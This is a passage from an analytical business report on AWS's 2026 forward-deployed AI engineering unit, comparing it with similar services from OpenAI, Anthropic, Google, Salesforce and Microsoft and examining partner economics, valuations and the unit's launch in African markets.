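The partner owns the harness permanently, and Chen said AWS only needs to see that it exists. This gives a partner a good reason to invest in one, but it could cause trouble for the customer, which AWS says should be able to run and extend its system alone. If the partner leaves and takes the 500 test claims with it, the insurer can keep using its agent but can't easily check whether a change to the payment rules has broken something. The insurer's contract should include a permanent licence to every part of the harness that the system needs, and should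 keep the insurer's own records and fraud rules out of the partner's copy.

A partner could also take its harness to another cloud, since an ontology is mostly text and MCP is open. AWS seems willing to accept this, but it is changing how it pays partners. *AWS’ 10 Big Partner Launches At re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that from 2027, AWS will begin basing partner incentives on the AWS revenue it can trace to each partner, programme by programme. AWS will measure this revenue with tags instead of estimating it. A partner will then have a direct financial reason to run the insurer's next agent on AWS.

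### More business or less?

Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of BizCloud Experts, a Texas firm in AWS's highest partner tier, called the new unit "a force multiplier". In *AWS’ Forward Deployed Engineers Is A ‘Force Multiplier For Partners’* (Haranas, 2026), he argues that AWS's engineers will build prototypes quickly and that somebody must then deploy them at scale. He also says AWS brings partners into every conversation with a customer. He worked at AWS for four years, until April 2026, and his firm depends on AWS for business.

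His argument also describes a different service from the one AWS announced. Vasquez wants pods to put whole workflows into production, which would leave partners less to deploy. But partners could still have plenty of work. If an insurer's AI agent pays only small claims in one region after the first 45 days, it needs months of further work before it covers the whole company, and a partner could do that work more cheaply than a pod.

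WWT, a company with $20 billion in revenue, already has its own Forward Deployed Unit that places engineers with customers. It expects more business from AWS, but it also sells services that a pod is unlikely to replace. Bushman told Millward that WWT helps customers control their AI spending and assesses whether their systems belong in the cloud, in their own data centers or in both. An AWS engineer is less suited to make that assessment because AWS benefits when customers choose its cloud.

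The unit is unlikely to take much of partner firms' total work. The research firm Omdia forecasts that more than $1 trillion will flow through the systems integration market in 2026, according to Channel Dive. If AWS had 3,000 engineers, and each pod completed eight engagements a year at an assumed $350,000, the unit would take in about $1.5 billion, or 0.15% of that market. But much of the market is ordinary IT work, and AWS could still win many of the most profitable AI projects.

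Partners are most vulnerable on price. *Forward-deployed Engineers*, an analysis by the research firm TBR, points out that a cloud company can treat the engineers as a loss leader and recover their cost from later cloud use. A consulting firm usually can't, so it has to charge for the work itself. If a partner's pod also costs $271,000 for 45 days, and the partner needs to keep 20% of its revenue after paying for the pod, it would have to charge about $339,000.

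| Situation | Fee the customer has to pay |
|---|---|
| No reuse and no AWS funding | $339,000 |
| The harness cuts the work by 30% | $237,000 |
| AWS contributes $100,000 | $239,000 |
| Both | $137,000 |

Partners can therefore compete on price only if they reuse a lot of earlier work, receive money from AWS, or have much cheaper staff. The funding that comes with the competency may matter more to them than the certificate. That funding would also make their profits depend on AWS, which sells a competing service.

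Taimur Rashid of AWS told CRN that AWS contributes software engineering and applied science, while partners contribute existing customer relationships, industry knowledge and "operational reach". A partner would most want to protect those customer relationships from AWS.

Partners can submit sales opportunities to AWS and pursue them jointly. According to CRN's *AWS Summit NYC*, an AI agent now assesses each submission and sends it to AWS's sales staff, to a sales process assisted by AI agents, or to the partner alone. In Amazon's data, partners who sell jointly report a 65% higher rate of closing deals and 54% larger deals. Some of that difference is probably because partners ask for help with their biggest and most promising customers, which are also the customers AWS might want for its own pods.

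AWS has tried to address a similar worry with a new tool that compares a partner's list of target customers with AWS's records. Chen told Haranas that nobody at AWS will see a company on the list if AWS has no record of it. The large companies most likely to get a pod are usually AWS customers already, so the promise usually doesn't cover them.

None of the partners CRN interviewed criticised the unit, but this is weak evidence that they are content, because firms hoping for referrals and funding have little to gain from complaining in public. AWS could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many engagements its partners lead and how often opportunities partners submitted ended with an AWS-only pod.

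### Smaller regional firms

Channel Dive left open whether AWS would include or bypass local resellers and regional managed service providers, which run other companies' IT systems. Vasquez was answering a question about these firms when she said "not fully there yet." The October credentials help a little, since a small partner's engineers can earn them too. But the competency also requires a high tier, two earlier competencies and proven engagements. A regional firm could struggle to get its first engagements without referrals from AWS, which go to firms that already have the competency. Subcontracting to a larger partner may be the easiest way for such a firm to take part.

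Partners can also sell to customers that AWS's pods won't serve. Eight days after the launch, Innovative Solutions (2026), a partner based in Rochester, New York, announced its own embedded engineers for companies without "direct access to AWS FDE". It offers a fixed-price assessment that includes a proof of concept, a fixed-price project to put one workflow into production, and a monthly retainer that keeps an engineer on the account. It was already a top-tier AWS partner with a two-year AWS agreement, so a typical small firm would find this harder to copy.

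Innovative Solutions ties its prices to results more clearly than AWS does. Customers can agree to pay a bonus on top of the fixed project fee if the system meets a set target. The firm keeps the fixed fee even if the system misses the target. Under the retainer, it earns a bonus for each cost-saving goal it reaches, such as a lower AWS bill. That could conflict with AWS's 2027 incentives, which will reward partners for AWS revenue, so customers who want a lower bill have reason to ask what AWS pays the firm.

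### The large consultancies

The biggest consulting firms have mostly responded by working with several technology companies at once. Deloitte (2026) announced in August that it was the first global systems integrator to staff and deliver one of Salesforce's forward-deployed engagements. TBR reports that Accenture launched a similar practice with Microsoft and that EY expanded its own Microsoft partnership. Capgemini and McKinsey are among the backers of OpenAI's deployment company, according to Forrester. AWS has been courting McKinsey, Bain and BCG through its invitation-only Business Outcomes Xcelerator programme.

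TBR expects partners to gain influence, partly because a consultancy can recommend an AI model without a conflict of interest. This argument is less convincing for a firm that has invested in one AI developer's deployment business or earns incentives from one cloud. TBR's stronger argument is that an agent often changes people's jobs, who approves what and who is responsible for mistakes, and consultancies have more experience with such changes than software engineers do. Julia White of AWS likewise told Millward that there was "huge demand" for partners who could help customers change their processes along with their technology.

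### A result from Caylent

Caylent, a California firm that also has a business unit for Anthropic's products, has published the most detailed result of any partner. In *AWS Star Caylent's FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI* (Haranas, 2026), Caylent says it has about 125 forward-deployed engineers and plans to retrain 200 more of its staff. That would bring the total to about 325, comparable to the hundreds of engineers AWS started its own unit with.

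Caylent's engineers helped Smarsh, which sells compliance software to financial firms, use Claude Code throughout its software development. In the first year, the project freed up to $10 million worth of engineers' and product managers' time. Test coverage rose by more than 30%, and the rate at which defects escaped testing fell by 40%.

The article calls this a saving of millions of dollars, but Smarsh put the freed time into other work, so its costs didn't necessarily fall. The $10 million is also the most favorable estimate, since it is given as "up to" that amount. To have a full year of results by October 2026, the project must have begun at least eight months before AWS announced its unit, so it is evidence of Caylent's ability, not of AWS's new training or certification. Val Henderson, Caylent's chief executive, attributed the result to Smarsh's willingness to rebuild how it worked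 from the foundation, and advised other customers to "take one step back" before trying to go faster.

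## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google organise the same service

Customers can also get on-site engineers from the companies whose AI models AWS resells. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a separate deployment company in May 2026, seven to eight weeks before AWS announced its unit, and Google Cloud had promised embedded engineers in April. All of them borrow from Palantir's approach, but they differ in who owns the business that employs the engineers, which affects the projects they choose and the products they recommend.

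### OpenAI's Deployment Company

OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company on May 11, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI owns most of the company and controls it. Its 19 partners are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by the private equity firm TPG.

An OpenAI engagement begins with a study of where AI would help the customer most. The customer's managers then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers build systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and controls. The service is close to what AWS offers, except that a customer who wants Anthropic's Claude can't get it through OpenAI.

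OpenAI staffed the company by buying other firms. The first was Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists that had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July the company agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, for an undisclosed price. According to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), the deal would add hundreds of forward-deployed engineers.

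The company had money and engineers before it had many customers. In July it was still choosing its first ones and planned to favor businesses that had worked with OpenAI for a long time, according to 赵's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. OpenAI was also lending the company engineers from its own field team. Colin Jarvis, who leads that team, said it places one to five engineers with a customer for months to years. AWS's pods are slightly larger and are meant to leave much sooner.

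The same article describes one result, from the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some agents check others' work. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The project shows how one experienced person can rescue a stalled pilot, but BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, and the tool still needs close supervision because it is wrong a fifth of the time.

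### Anthropic's Ode

Anthropic announced its venture on May 4 with Goldman Sachs and two private equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. The venture targets mid-sized companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) gives community banks and regional health systems as examples of organisations that could benefit from AI but lack the staff to build and run it. Anthropic leaves the largest companies mainly to consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, so its venture competes less directly with AWS than OpenAI's does.

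The venture took the name Ode with Anthropic in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describe it as a standalone company built around Fractional AI, a services firm it acquired in May, whose founders now run Ode. Anthropic engineers work alongside its staff, and the systems use Claude. By late August it had a senior engineering team of about 160, according to another Wall Street Journal report summarised in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

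Ode also bought Casper Studios, a smaller firm it had worked with before. Millward (2026), in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, reports that the two firms had reduced bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70% at Sphera, a software company. The figure comes from Ode, and it is unclear what a 70% reduction in bottlenecks means.

Ode's engineers work in pods of three at Chamberlain, a maker of garage-door openers that Blackstone owns. They are helping to build a "digital doorman" that uses cameras to recognise familiar faces and report deliveries. Parekh writes that Chamberlain now expects $500 million of annual revenue from this business by 2030, up from an earlier projection of at most $160 million. The forecast comes from a company whose owner also owns part of Ode.

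Ode is trying to get paid for results. The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that AI developers and private equity firms were still working out how to charge clients of these ventures. AWS, by contrast, had chosen fixed prices by the time its unit launched.

### Google Cloud's partner fund and engineers

On April 22, Google Cloud (2026) announced a $750 million fund for its 120,000 partner firms. The fund would pay for training, prototypes, agent development and teams of Google engineers, who would work alongside large consultancies, including Accenture, Capgemini and Deloitte, on the consultancies' projects. Bloomberg Government's *Google Sets Up $750 Million Fund for Consultants to Adopt AI* (2026) reports that Google planned to spend the money within 12 months. AWS has given no deadline for spending its $1 billion.

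If Google divided the fund equally, each partner would get $6,250, which is less than one AWS pod member costs for a week. Google will almost certainly concentrate the money on far fewer firms.

In May, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, announced a new organisation of AI engineers within the division that sells to customers. CIO Dive counted 59 distinct roles in Google's job listings, in the United States and in cities such as London and Hong Kong. The Decoder's *Google is hiring hundreds of engineers to help customers adopt its AI* reported that Google was also talking to Blackstone, KKR and EQT about giving the companies they own access to its models. Blackstone was already backing Anthropic's venture.

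The fund mainly promotes Gemini, Google's own family of AI models. Some of it supports specialist firms that agreed to start practices around Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for building and using agents at work. Northslope, one of nine such firms, agreed less than three months later to sell itself to OpenAI's Deployment Company. Whether or not Northslope had received any money by then, the sale shows the risk of a partner fund, which is that a competitor can buy a firm after Google has paid to train its engineers.

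### Salesforce and Microsoft

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, set up its team in April 2025 to help customers use Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Salesforce Ben, an independent site about the company, reports that Salesforce planned to expand the team to 1,000 people. Salesforce also has a network of partner firms for the same work, made up of Accenture, Deloitte and more than 30 others.

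Microsoft announced its Frontier Company in July, two days after the AWS launch. It promised $2.5 billion and 6,000 industry and engineering experts, and said the offer went beyond forward-deployed engineering. Early customers include Unilever and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers* (2026).

Despite its name, Frontier Company is part of Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent research firm, reported that the unit appeared to be a makeover of existing consulting groups, that its 6,000 people included salespeople, and that the $2.5 billion might not be new money. A rough calculation supports some of this suspicion. At the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for an AWS engineer, 6,000 people would use up $2.5 billion in about 12.5 months, so Microsoft either expects customers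 to pay much of the cost soon or will draw on other budgets.

The table compares the services. The staff figures come from different months and count different kinds of employee.

| Service | Owner | Announced money | Staff | Main customers | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS FDE | Amazon | $1 billion | Probably hundreds at launch, thousands planned | Large and regulated organisations | AWS's cloud, with a choice of models |
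| OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI holds a majority | Over $4 billion | Hundreds | Long-standing OpenAI customers first | OpenAI's models |
| Ode with Anthropic | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and others | $1.5 billion | About 160 engineers | Mid-sized companies | Claude |
| Google Cloud's engineers and fund | Google | $750 million for partners | Hiring hundreds | Google's customers and its partners' clients | Google Cloud and mainly Gemini |
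| Salesforce's team | Salesforce | Not disclosed | 1,000 planned | Agentforce customers | Agentforce |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | Microsoft | $2.5 billion | 6,000, including salespeople | Large companies | Microsoft's existing tools |

### Are the $4 billion and $1.5 billion valuations?

Quartz, citing TechCrunch, described the $4 billion and $1.5 billion figures as valuations. OpenAI called its figure an investment in its announcement, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure. The most useful account is Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026), which relies on several unnamed sources.

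OpenAI's $4 billion came from investors, who valued the venture at $10 billion before the investment and therefore about $14 billion after it. If all $4 billion bought new shares on those terms, the buyers received roughly 29% of the venture. Axios reported that OpenAI would invest about $500 million. If that was part of the $4 billion, the outside investors' share was 25%.

For Ode, both descriptions are correct. Its backers committed $1.5 billion and valued the whole company at about the same amount, so they gave almost no value to anything except the cash. Parekh says Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman contributed around $300 million each. If all the backers paid the same price per share, each of the three would own about a fifth of the company.

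OpenAI's venture was valued at $10 billion when it had few customers, but OpenAI offered investors unusual terms. Axios reported that they can leave after five years with a 17.5% gain, guaranteed by OpenAI, in return for a limit on how much they can earn. The article doesn't make clear whether the 17.5% is a total or an annual rate. On $100 million, the gain would be $17.5 million, or about 3.3% a year, if it is a total, and $124 million if it is an annual rate, compounded. Either way, investors with a guaranteed profit have less reason to worry about overpaying, so the $10 billion is a poor measure of what the business is worth.

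None of these sums is directly comparable with AWS's $1 billion, which is a spending commitment by a single owner. They also don't measure how much work each company can do now. Ode's 160 engineers would cost about $64 million a year at $400,000 each, so $1.5 billion would pay them for 23 years. Ode must intend to hire many more people, buy more firms, or both.

### Was AWS the first large cloud company?

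Ten weeks before the AWS launch, Google Cloud promised to embed its engineers in customer projects, and in May Kurian was hiring for a dedicated organisation. He also wrote that having such engineers was "not new for Google Cloud". Constellation Research described the AWS launch as following Google's plans. Taken literally, two published claims are therefore wrong: that AWS was the first major hyperscaler (a company that runs one of the largest clouds) to announce this kind of initiative (Quartz), and that it was the first cloud giant to copy Palantir's method (Constantin, 2026, *AWS puts $1bn into forward-deployed AI engineers*).

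AWS was probably the first large cloud company to put its own engineers for this work in a separate business unit and announce a budget of at least $1 billion. Google's organisation is part of its sales division, and its $750 million is mostly for partners. But part of AWS's budget also goes to partners, so the distinction is not clear-cut.

It is unclear which company did this work first. Taimur Rashid said in August that AWS had been doing it for three years, and Kurian gave no starting date for Google. Microsoft's older consulting groups may have done some of it too.

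### How ownership changes the incentives

An internal unit such as AWS's can charge little for a pod and recover the cost from the customer's cloud bill, which gives its engineers a reason to choose designs that use more of the parent's services. A separate company must eventually earn money from the engineering itself, because its outside shareholders don't receive the parent's other income. This should make it more careful about unprofitable projects, although OpenAI and Anthropic themselves also earn money from the models that the new systems use. A separate company also has more freedom to set its own pay and buy other firms.

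The owners of such a company can therefore want different things. Suppose Anthropic and a private equity firm each own a fifth of Ode, and the private equity firm also owns the insurer. Ode charges the insurer $1 million for an agent and makes a profit of $200,000, so each owner's share is $40,000. The agent uses $240,000 worth of Claude a year. If an engineer could halve that bill with a more efficient design, the private equity firm would welcome the saving, while Anthropic would lose $120,000 a year in sales. Anthropic might still approve, since satisfied customers buy more later, but it would be less keen than the private equity firm.

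OpenAI's majority makes it easier for OpenAI to settle this kind of disagreement in its own favor. Its guarantee also leaves it with more of the risk, because it may have to pay the Deployment Company's investors their profit even if the company fails.

Using a partner fund, Google avoids hiring thousands of people and taking responsibility for every late project. It can also reach customers who already trust a consultancy, but it has less control over the work. The Next Web's *Google puts $750 million behind the consultants it needs* (2026) reports that partners earn up to $7.05 for every dollar a customer spends on Google Cloud, close to the $7.13 target AWS has given its own partners. Consultancies that sell that much labour may be reluctant to let AI agents shorten projects.

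Peter Bryant, an analyst at Omdia, told CIO Dive that vendors' engineers would spend at most a month on site and that the best partners would know how to continue the engineers' work. His estimate fits a partner fund better than the long engagements Jarvis described at OpenAI. A bank that needs its lending process redesigned might prefer OpenAI's approach, while one that already has a good consultancy may need a Google engineer only for a few technical problems.

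### Why investors can supply customers

Private equity firms own many companies with similar problems, and they usually appoint directors and influence large purchases. An AI developer that persuades one investment firm gets introductions to dozens of possible customers. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) reported during the negotiations that OpenAI's investors would also be its venture's first customers, and that this would be much faster than approaching each company separately. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. GIC (2026), the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that backs Ode, said the network of Ode's investors includes hundreds of companies.

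The investors also need the service themselves. According to 0100 Conferences, which cites TechCrunch, Blackstone had the idea for Ode after struggling to introduce AI consistently across the companies it owned. It found ordinary consultancies too broad and small AI firms too hard to expand. Private equity firms also own many software companies, whose business AI could undercut, so a share in an AI venture offers some protection if those companies lose value.

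For most of them, the gain from better-run companies could easily exceed the profit from the engineering. In the insurer example, suppose the agent adds $500,000 a year to the insurer's profit after running costs, and buyers pay ten times annual profit for an insurer. The owner could then sell the insurer for $5 million more, a gain of $4 million after the $1 million fee. The owner's share of Ode's profit on the project is only $40,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why an investor might accept a low return from Ode itself.

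This arrangement gives the investor a good reason to care whether the agent works. It could still be bad for the insurer if its owner pressed it to hire Ode when AWS or a local firm would do the job better. Early sales within the group are also weak evidence of whether unconnected customers want the service. Ode plans to sell well beyond companies its investors own, and those sales will be a better test of demand.

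Some investors already have overlapping interests. Goldman Sachs is a founding partner of both ventures, although Axios had heard that investors in one were not supposed to invest in the other. Axios explained this by saying that both AI developers want the bank's help selling shares to the public. Apollo backs Ode, and an Apollo fund owns Trace3, a technology services firm that announced its own partnership with Anthropic in August. The two companies could compete for the same Claude project.

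An earlier joint venture of this kind is Avanade, which Microsoft and Accenture founded in 2000 to install Microsoft's products in large companies. Accenture later took control and Microsoft kept a minority stake. The services firm can thus become more important to the venture than the technology company, though OpenAI's majority makes this less likely at the Deployment Company.

### How AWS can work with OpenAI and Anthropic

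At the launch, an AWS spokesperson told Quartz that the company expected to work alongside engineers from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give details of partner programmes later. These competitors can work together because a working agent needs a model, a cloud and somebody to build it, and a customer can buy these from different companies.

| Who builds the insurer's agent | Model and cloud | What AWS earns | What Anthropic earns |
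|---|---|---|---|
| AWS pod | Claude, bought through AWS | The pod's fee, cloud revenue and part of the model revenue | Part of the model revenue |
| Ode | Claude, bought through AWS | Cloud revenue and part of the model revenue | Part of the model revenue and a share of Ode's profit |
| Ode | Claude on another cloud | Nothing from this project | Model revenue and a share of Ode's profit |
| AWS pod | An Amazon model on AWS | The pod's fee and all the cloud and model revenue | Nothing from this project |

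If Ode builds the agent on AWS, AWS gets the cloud revenue without paying for a pod. AWS should therefore be willing to let Ode serve customers that AWS has no engineers for. The same applies to OpenAI, whose models AWS also sells. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) counts AWS among OpenAI's most important recent partnerships.

As a shareholder, Amazon has another reason to want Anthropic to do well. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's largest equity investors and its largest revenue counterparties. Amazon could lose the insurer's cloud business to Google and still benefit slightly from the insurer's use of Claude.

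The main competition comes earlier, when a customer is deciding what to buy. An OpenAI engineer who studies the insurer's problems has no obvious reason to recommend AWS over another cloud, and an AWS engineer has no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI's models to Claude. The company whose engineers arrive first can also suggest the next project. Joshua Bushman of World Wide Technology believes customers choose a cloud and a model before any engineers arrive. If he is right, the companies have less to compete for.

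A customer can work with both OpenAI and AWS, as BBVA has done. It helped found OpenAI's Deployment Company and used an OpenAI engineer for its credit tool, and also tested AWS Context on loan processing. Those were separate projects, so they don't show how well engineers from the two companies would work in the same team. Such a team would have to agree in advance who fixes an agent that starts refusing valid claims when nobody knows whether the model or the data is at fault.

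Customers may also be reluctant to let an AI developer's staff study their business. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells an alternative, has warned that AI developers collect customers' data and ideas and will eventually compete with them. A company with valuable trade secrets could still reasonably share his concern. Parekh reports that in August Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, to help detect attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI was previewing a way to detect misuse without keeping the data. AWS can offer more distance from the model developers, though an online shop might worry more about Amazon itself, its biggest competitor.

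### The job market for these engineers

Demand for forward-deployed engineers was rising quickly before any of these ventures existed. Job postings rose ninefold (800%) between January and September 2025, according to an analysis by Indeed and the Financial Times that Salesforce cites, though probably from a small base. LinkedIn's 42-fold increase covers a longer period and includes similar roles, so the two figures don't conflict.

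The salaries are high but not extraordinary for American technology companies. In May, Google advertised a dozen of these jobs in the New York and Atlanta areas with base pay of $127,000 to $183,000. The July AWS posting offered $168,000 to $262,000. Much of the difference may reflect seniority. Neither range includes shares, which can be a large part of pay at both companies. Advertised salaries also exclude the cost of hiring engineers by buying their employer, as OpenAI and Ode have done.

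Google has apparently made hiring faster as well. Gergely wrote in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that he had heard Google had replaced four to six interviews over several weeks with as few as two in two days. That would help Google compete for good candidates but give it less time to identify weak ones. The Information reported that the AI developers' joint ventures were also working out how to hire enough engineers.

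Estimates of the supply are much less reliable. *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are AI's Hottest New Job Title* (Torres, 2026) cites an unnamed study that found only 2,000 engineers in the United States with the skills to produce measurable returns from AI. Microsoft says it alone has three times that many experts for this work, although some are salespeople and some presumably work abroad. The figure is close to useless for planning without the study's definition of a qualified engineer.

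Ray Wang at Constellation Research complains that many people with the title of forward-deployed engineer (FDE) aren't doing the job. Salesforce Ben noticed that Salesforce had listed one of its FDE vacancies as a sales role, even though the work included writing code. Other people have moved into the job from related roles. Sarah Khalid, who had spent three years as an architect helping Salesforce's customers, became an FDE when her team restructured. "I didn't plan on becoming an FDE," she said. Some of these people will be very good at the job, but a customer can't tell from the title. It should ask what each engineer in its pod has already put into production.

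## The August 2026 launch in African markets

Jonathan Allen of AWS presented the new unit to African companies on August 19, 2026, at the AWS summit in Johannesburg, seven weeks after the launch in Washington. By early December, AWS had not announced an African customer, a local team, a budget for the continent or a start date for pods there. African companies may be able to hire a pod, but there is no public evidence that any has.

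### What was new in Johannesburg

Allen mostly repeated the June announcement. *AWS invests $1bn to embed AI-forward engineers* (Davison, 2026) attributes several sentences to him that Amazon had already published under Francessca Vasquez's name. The Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM reported the investment as new on August 21. Its story, which appears in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), mentions no Kenyan customer, team or start date.

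The argument that the unit suits Africa was new in August. *$1bn AWS engineering firm to accelerate African AI* (Malinga, 2026) quotes Allen as saying that the model "could become increasingly relevant" as African businesses move beyond proofs of concept. The claim is cautious, and the customers Allen cited were the same ones as in June, none of them African.

In August, AWS acknowledged that it was too early to share African case studies, Marketing Edge reported. That was fair then, because even the earliest 45-day engagements had barely ended, but by early December there had been time for three in a row. AWS could still be working with African customers who don't want publicity. It listed executives of two large South African banks, FirstRand and Standard Bank, among the summit's keynote speakers. Both are the kind of regulated customer the unit wants, but AWS hasn't said that either has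 hired a pod.

Jyoti Ball, AWS's general manager for sub-Saharan Africa, said an East African insurer had used an AI agent and Amazon technology to take a product from concept to production in 20 days (Malinga, 2026, *AWS puts $2.3bn behind Africa’s cloud, AI future*). This is the closest thing to an African result, but she didn't credit the new unit with it. If the insurer did the work without visiting engineers, it took less than half the time AWS plans for a pod, which suggests that some African companies can do such work without them.

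Little has happened in public since. *Amazon's growing SA footprint drives talent demand* (Malinga, 2026) reported in November that AWS was advertising for software developers in South Africa, but did not report that any of the jobs were in the unit. AWS also launched its certification for partner firms that month, but named no holders in Africa or elsewhere. In Kenya, the authority that runs the Konza technology city signed an agreement with AWS in August covering cloud services, skills and an Outpost (AWS hardware that runs at the customer's own site), according to *Konza's Technopolis Authority Signs AWS Agreement* (Whitehead, 2026). That could give Kenyan organisations more local computing, but it is a different service from a pod.

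### The $1.5 billion for data centers

Ball also told the summit that AWS had committed "a further $1.5 billion until 2029" to Africa. The $1.5 billion is separate from the unit's $1 billion, and AWS's *South Africa Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) lists it as investment in the Cape Town region, a group of data centers opened in 2020.

The commitment is also at least two years old. ITWeb Africa's *AWS to invest over a billion dollars to boost cloud, AI* (2024) reported it as $1.7 billion after the Johannesburg summit of August 2024. Although the dollar figure has changed, the rand figure has stayed the same. CIO Africa's *AWS Investment In Africa To Reach $1.7B By 2029* gives an amount in rand that matches the plan in a study AWS summarises in *Amazon Web Services investment in South Africa results in economic ripple effect*.

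| Source | Already invested | Further commitment to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Study by AWS | R15.6 billion, through 2022 | R30.4 billion |
| CIO Africa, on the 2024 summit | R15.6 billion ($875 million) | R30.4 billion ($1.7 billion) |
| 2026 fact sheet from AWS | R15.6 billion ($819 million) | R30.4 billion ($1.5 billion) |

*AI and cloud set to transform Africa* (Gibson, 2026) reported that $890 million had already been invested. This could be the same R15.6 billion converted at a different exchange rate, or a misheard "819".

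In 2026, AWS was still giving R15.6 billion as its total spending to date, although the study behind that figure counted spending only to the end of 2022. AWS has almost certainly spent more since then, so some of the "further" R30.4 billion has probably been spent already. The $2.3 billion in Malinga's headline is the sum of the two amounts, so it covers more than a decade of spending.

The money could still help a pod's customers by paying for more servers and services nearby, but it doesn't pay for engineers to work with those customers.

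### Which AI models run in Cape Town

The Cape Town region offers 154 services, by Ball's count. These probably include most of the databases, monitoring and access controls that an agent needs, but the choice of AI models is limited. In mid-2026, *Constraint-Native AI. Inverting The Pyramid* counted seven models on Bedrock in Cape Town, compared with 59 in Mumbai and 50 in São Paulo. Its author, idosum, works at AfricAI Group, which builds AI systems for African companies and could compete with a pod.

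Customers in Cape Town can also use models that run elsewhere. HKU SPACE's *Scale AI in South Africa using Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference* (2026), a copy of an AWS post from January, explains that for the Claude 4.5 models, Bedrock received requests in Cape Town and sent them to any region with spare capacity, while the logs stayed in South Africa. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends global routing for customers with no limits on where their data may go, and a single region for those with strict rules about it.

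Suppose a South African insurer has promised its customers to keep their claims in the country. If its agent uses Claude through global routing, the text of each claim could go abroad even though the database and logs stay in Cape Town. The insurer would have to choose a model that runs locally or remove personal details before sending anything. When AWS announced the region in 2018, it assured customers that their content "won't move unless they move it", according to All Things Distributed's *An AWS Region is coming to South Africa* (2018). AWS can argue that the promise still holds because the customer chooses the routing, but a pod would need to explain that choice to the insurer's lawyers before building anything.

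AWS's December announcements included a way to run Anthropic's models on customers' own premises, which could help if AWS offers it in South Africa.

### Data laws in three countries

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) lets companies send personal data abroad if, for example, the recipient is required to protect it to a similar standard or the person concerned agrees. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also allows transfers with safeguards, but lets the government require companies to process certain data on servers in Kenya. Nigeria's 2023 data protection act allows transfers to places with adequate protection, but under separate government guidelines, public-sector data should stay in Nigeria. Banks and insurers may also have to satisfy their own regulators.

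An ordinary company in any of these countries could therefore probably hire a pod and use a foreign model legally, though its lawyers would need time to check. A Kenyan or Nigerian government agency would have more trouble, because AWS's only African cloud region is abroad, in Cape Town. Microsoft and Google also have one region each in Africa, both in South Africa, according to *The public cloud is PERFECT for Africa* by TelcoDR, which promotes public cloud to telecom companies. TelcoDR also lists smaller AWS sites, called Local Zones, in Nigeria and Kenya. These run only some of AWS's services, so a pod might have to redesign a system that it could install in Cape Town without changes.

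A company that must keep all its data and processing local also depends on scarce computing capacity. GSMA's *MWC25 Kigali* (2025) puts Africa's share of the world's data center capacity below 1%, though the continent has 18% of the world's population. *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026) reported in November that Cassava, an African technology company, had opened a site in Cape Town with 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Boyd Chislett of Cassava said this wasn't enough, and that 40,000 GPUs would need over 100 megawatts of capacity. The shortage is real, although Chislett has a commercial interest in pointing it out. It matters less to a company that can send its requests to data centers abroad.

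### Dollar prices and local salaries

AWS lists its prices in dollars, while most African customers earn rand, shillings or naira. AWS has converted its R30.4 billion commitment to dollars twice, at implied rates of about 17.9 and 20.3 rand to the dollar. A move from the first rate to the second would raise the bill for an agent that costs $20,000 a month to run from about R358,000 to R405,000. The risk is greater in Nigeria, where the naira lost roughly two thirds of its value against the dollar between mid-2023 and early 2024. That fall would have roughly tripled the same bill in naira.

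Usage is also hard to predict. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December that unpredictable AI bills were holding back the adoption of agents (Goldstuck, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). A fixed price for the engagement doesn't cover these running costs.

According to idosum, African developers have dealt with high costs by using cheap models for routine work and the most capable ones only for tasks that need them. A pod could design a system this way, and customers should ask for it.

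The engineers would be expensive by local standards. A 45-day pod costs AWS about $271,000 if each engineer costs $400,000 a year. If an experienced engineer in South Africa costs $80,000 a year, the same money would employ a local team of the same size for more than seven months. A customer that paid the pod's full cost would therefore need it to work about five times as fast as the local team to get the same value for money.

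If AWS staffed its pods locally, an engagement would cost it about $54,000 on the same assumption. If it charged no fee, it would need about $141,000 of added cloud spending to recover that cost, instead of $702,000. At that cost, AWS might find it worthwhile to serve many African companies that could never justify an American pod. The lack of a local team is therefore the most important gap in the August launch.

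AWS would have a good base for a local pod in South Africa. Robert Koen, Amazon's managing director for sub-Saharan Africa, told Malinga that the company employs more than 4,000 people in the country, mostly in AWS and customer support. Engineers there also helped develop EC2, the AWS service that rents out processing power. But the pod would recruit experienced people from the same pool as its customers.

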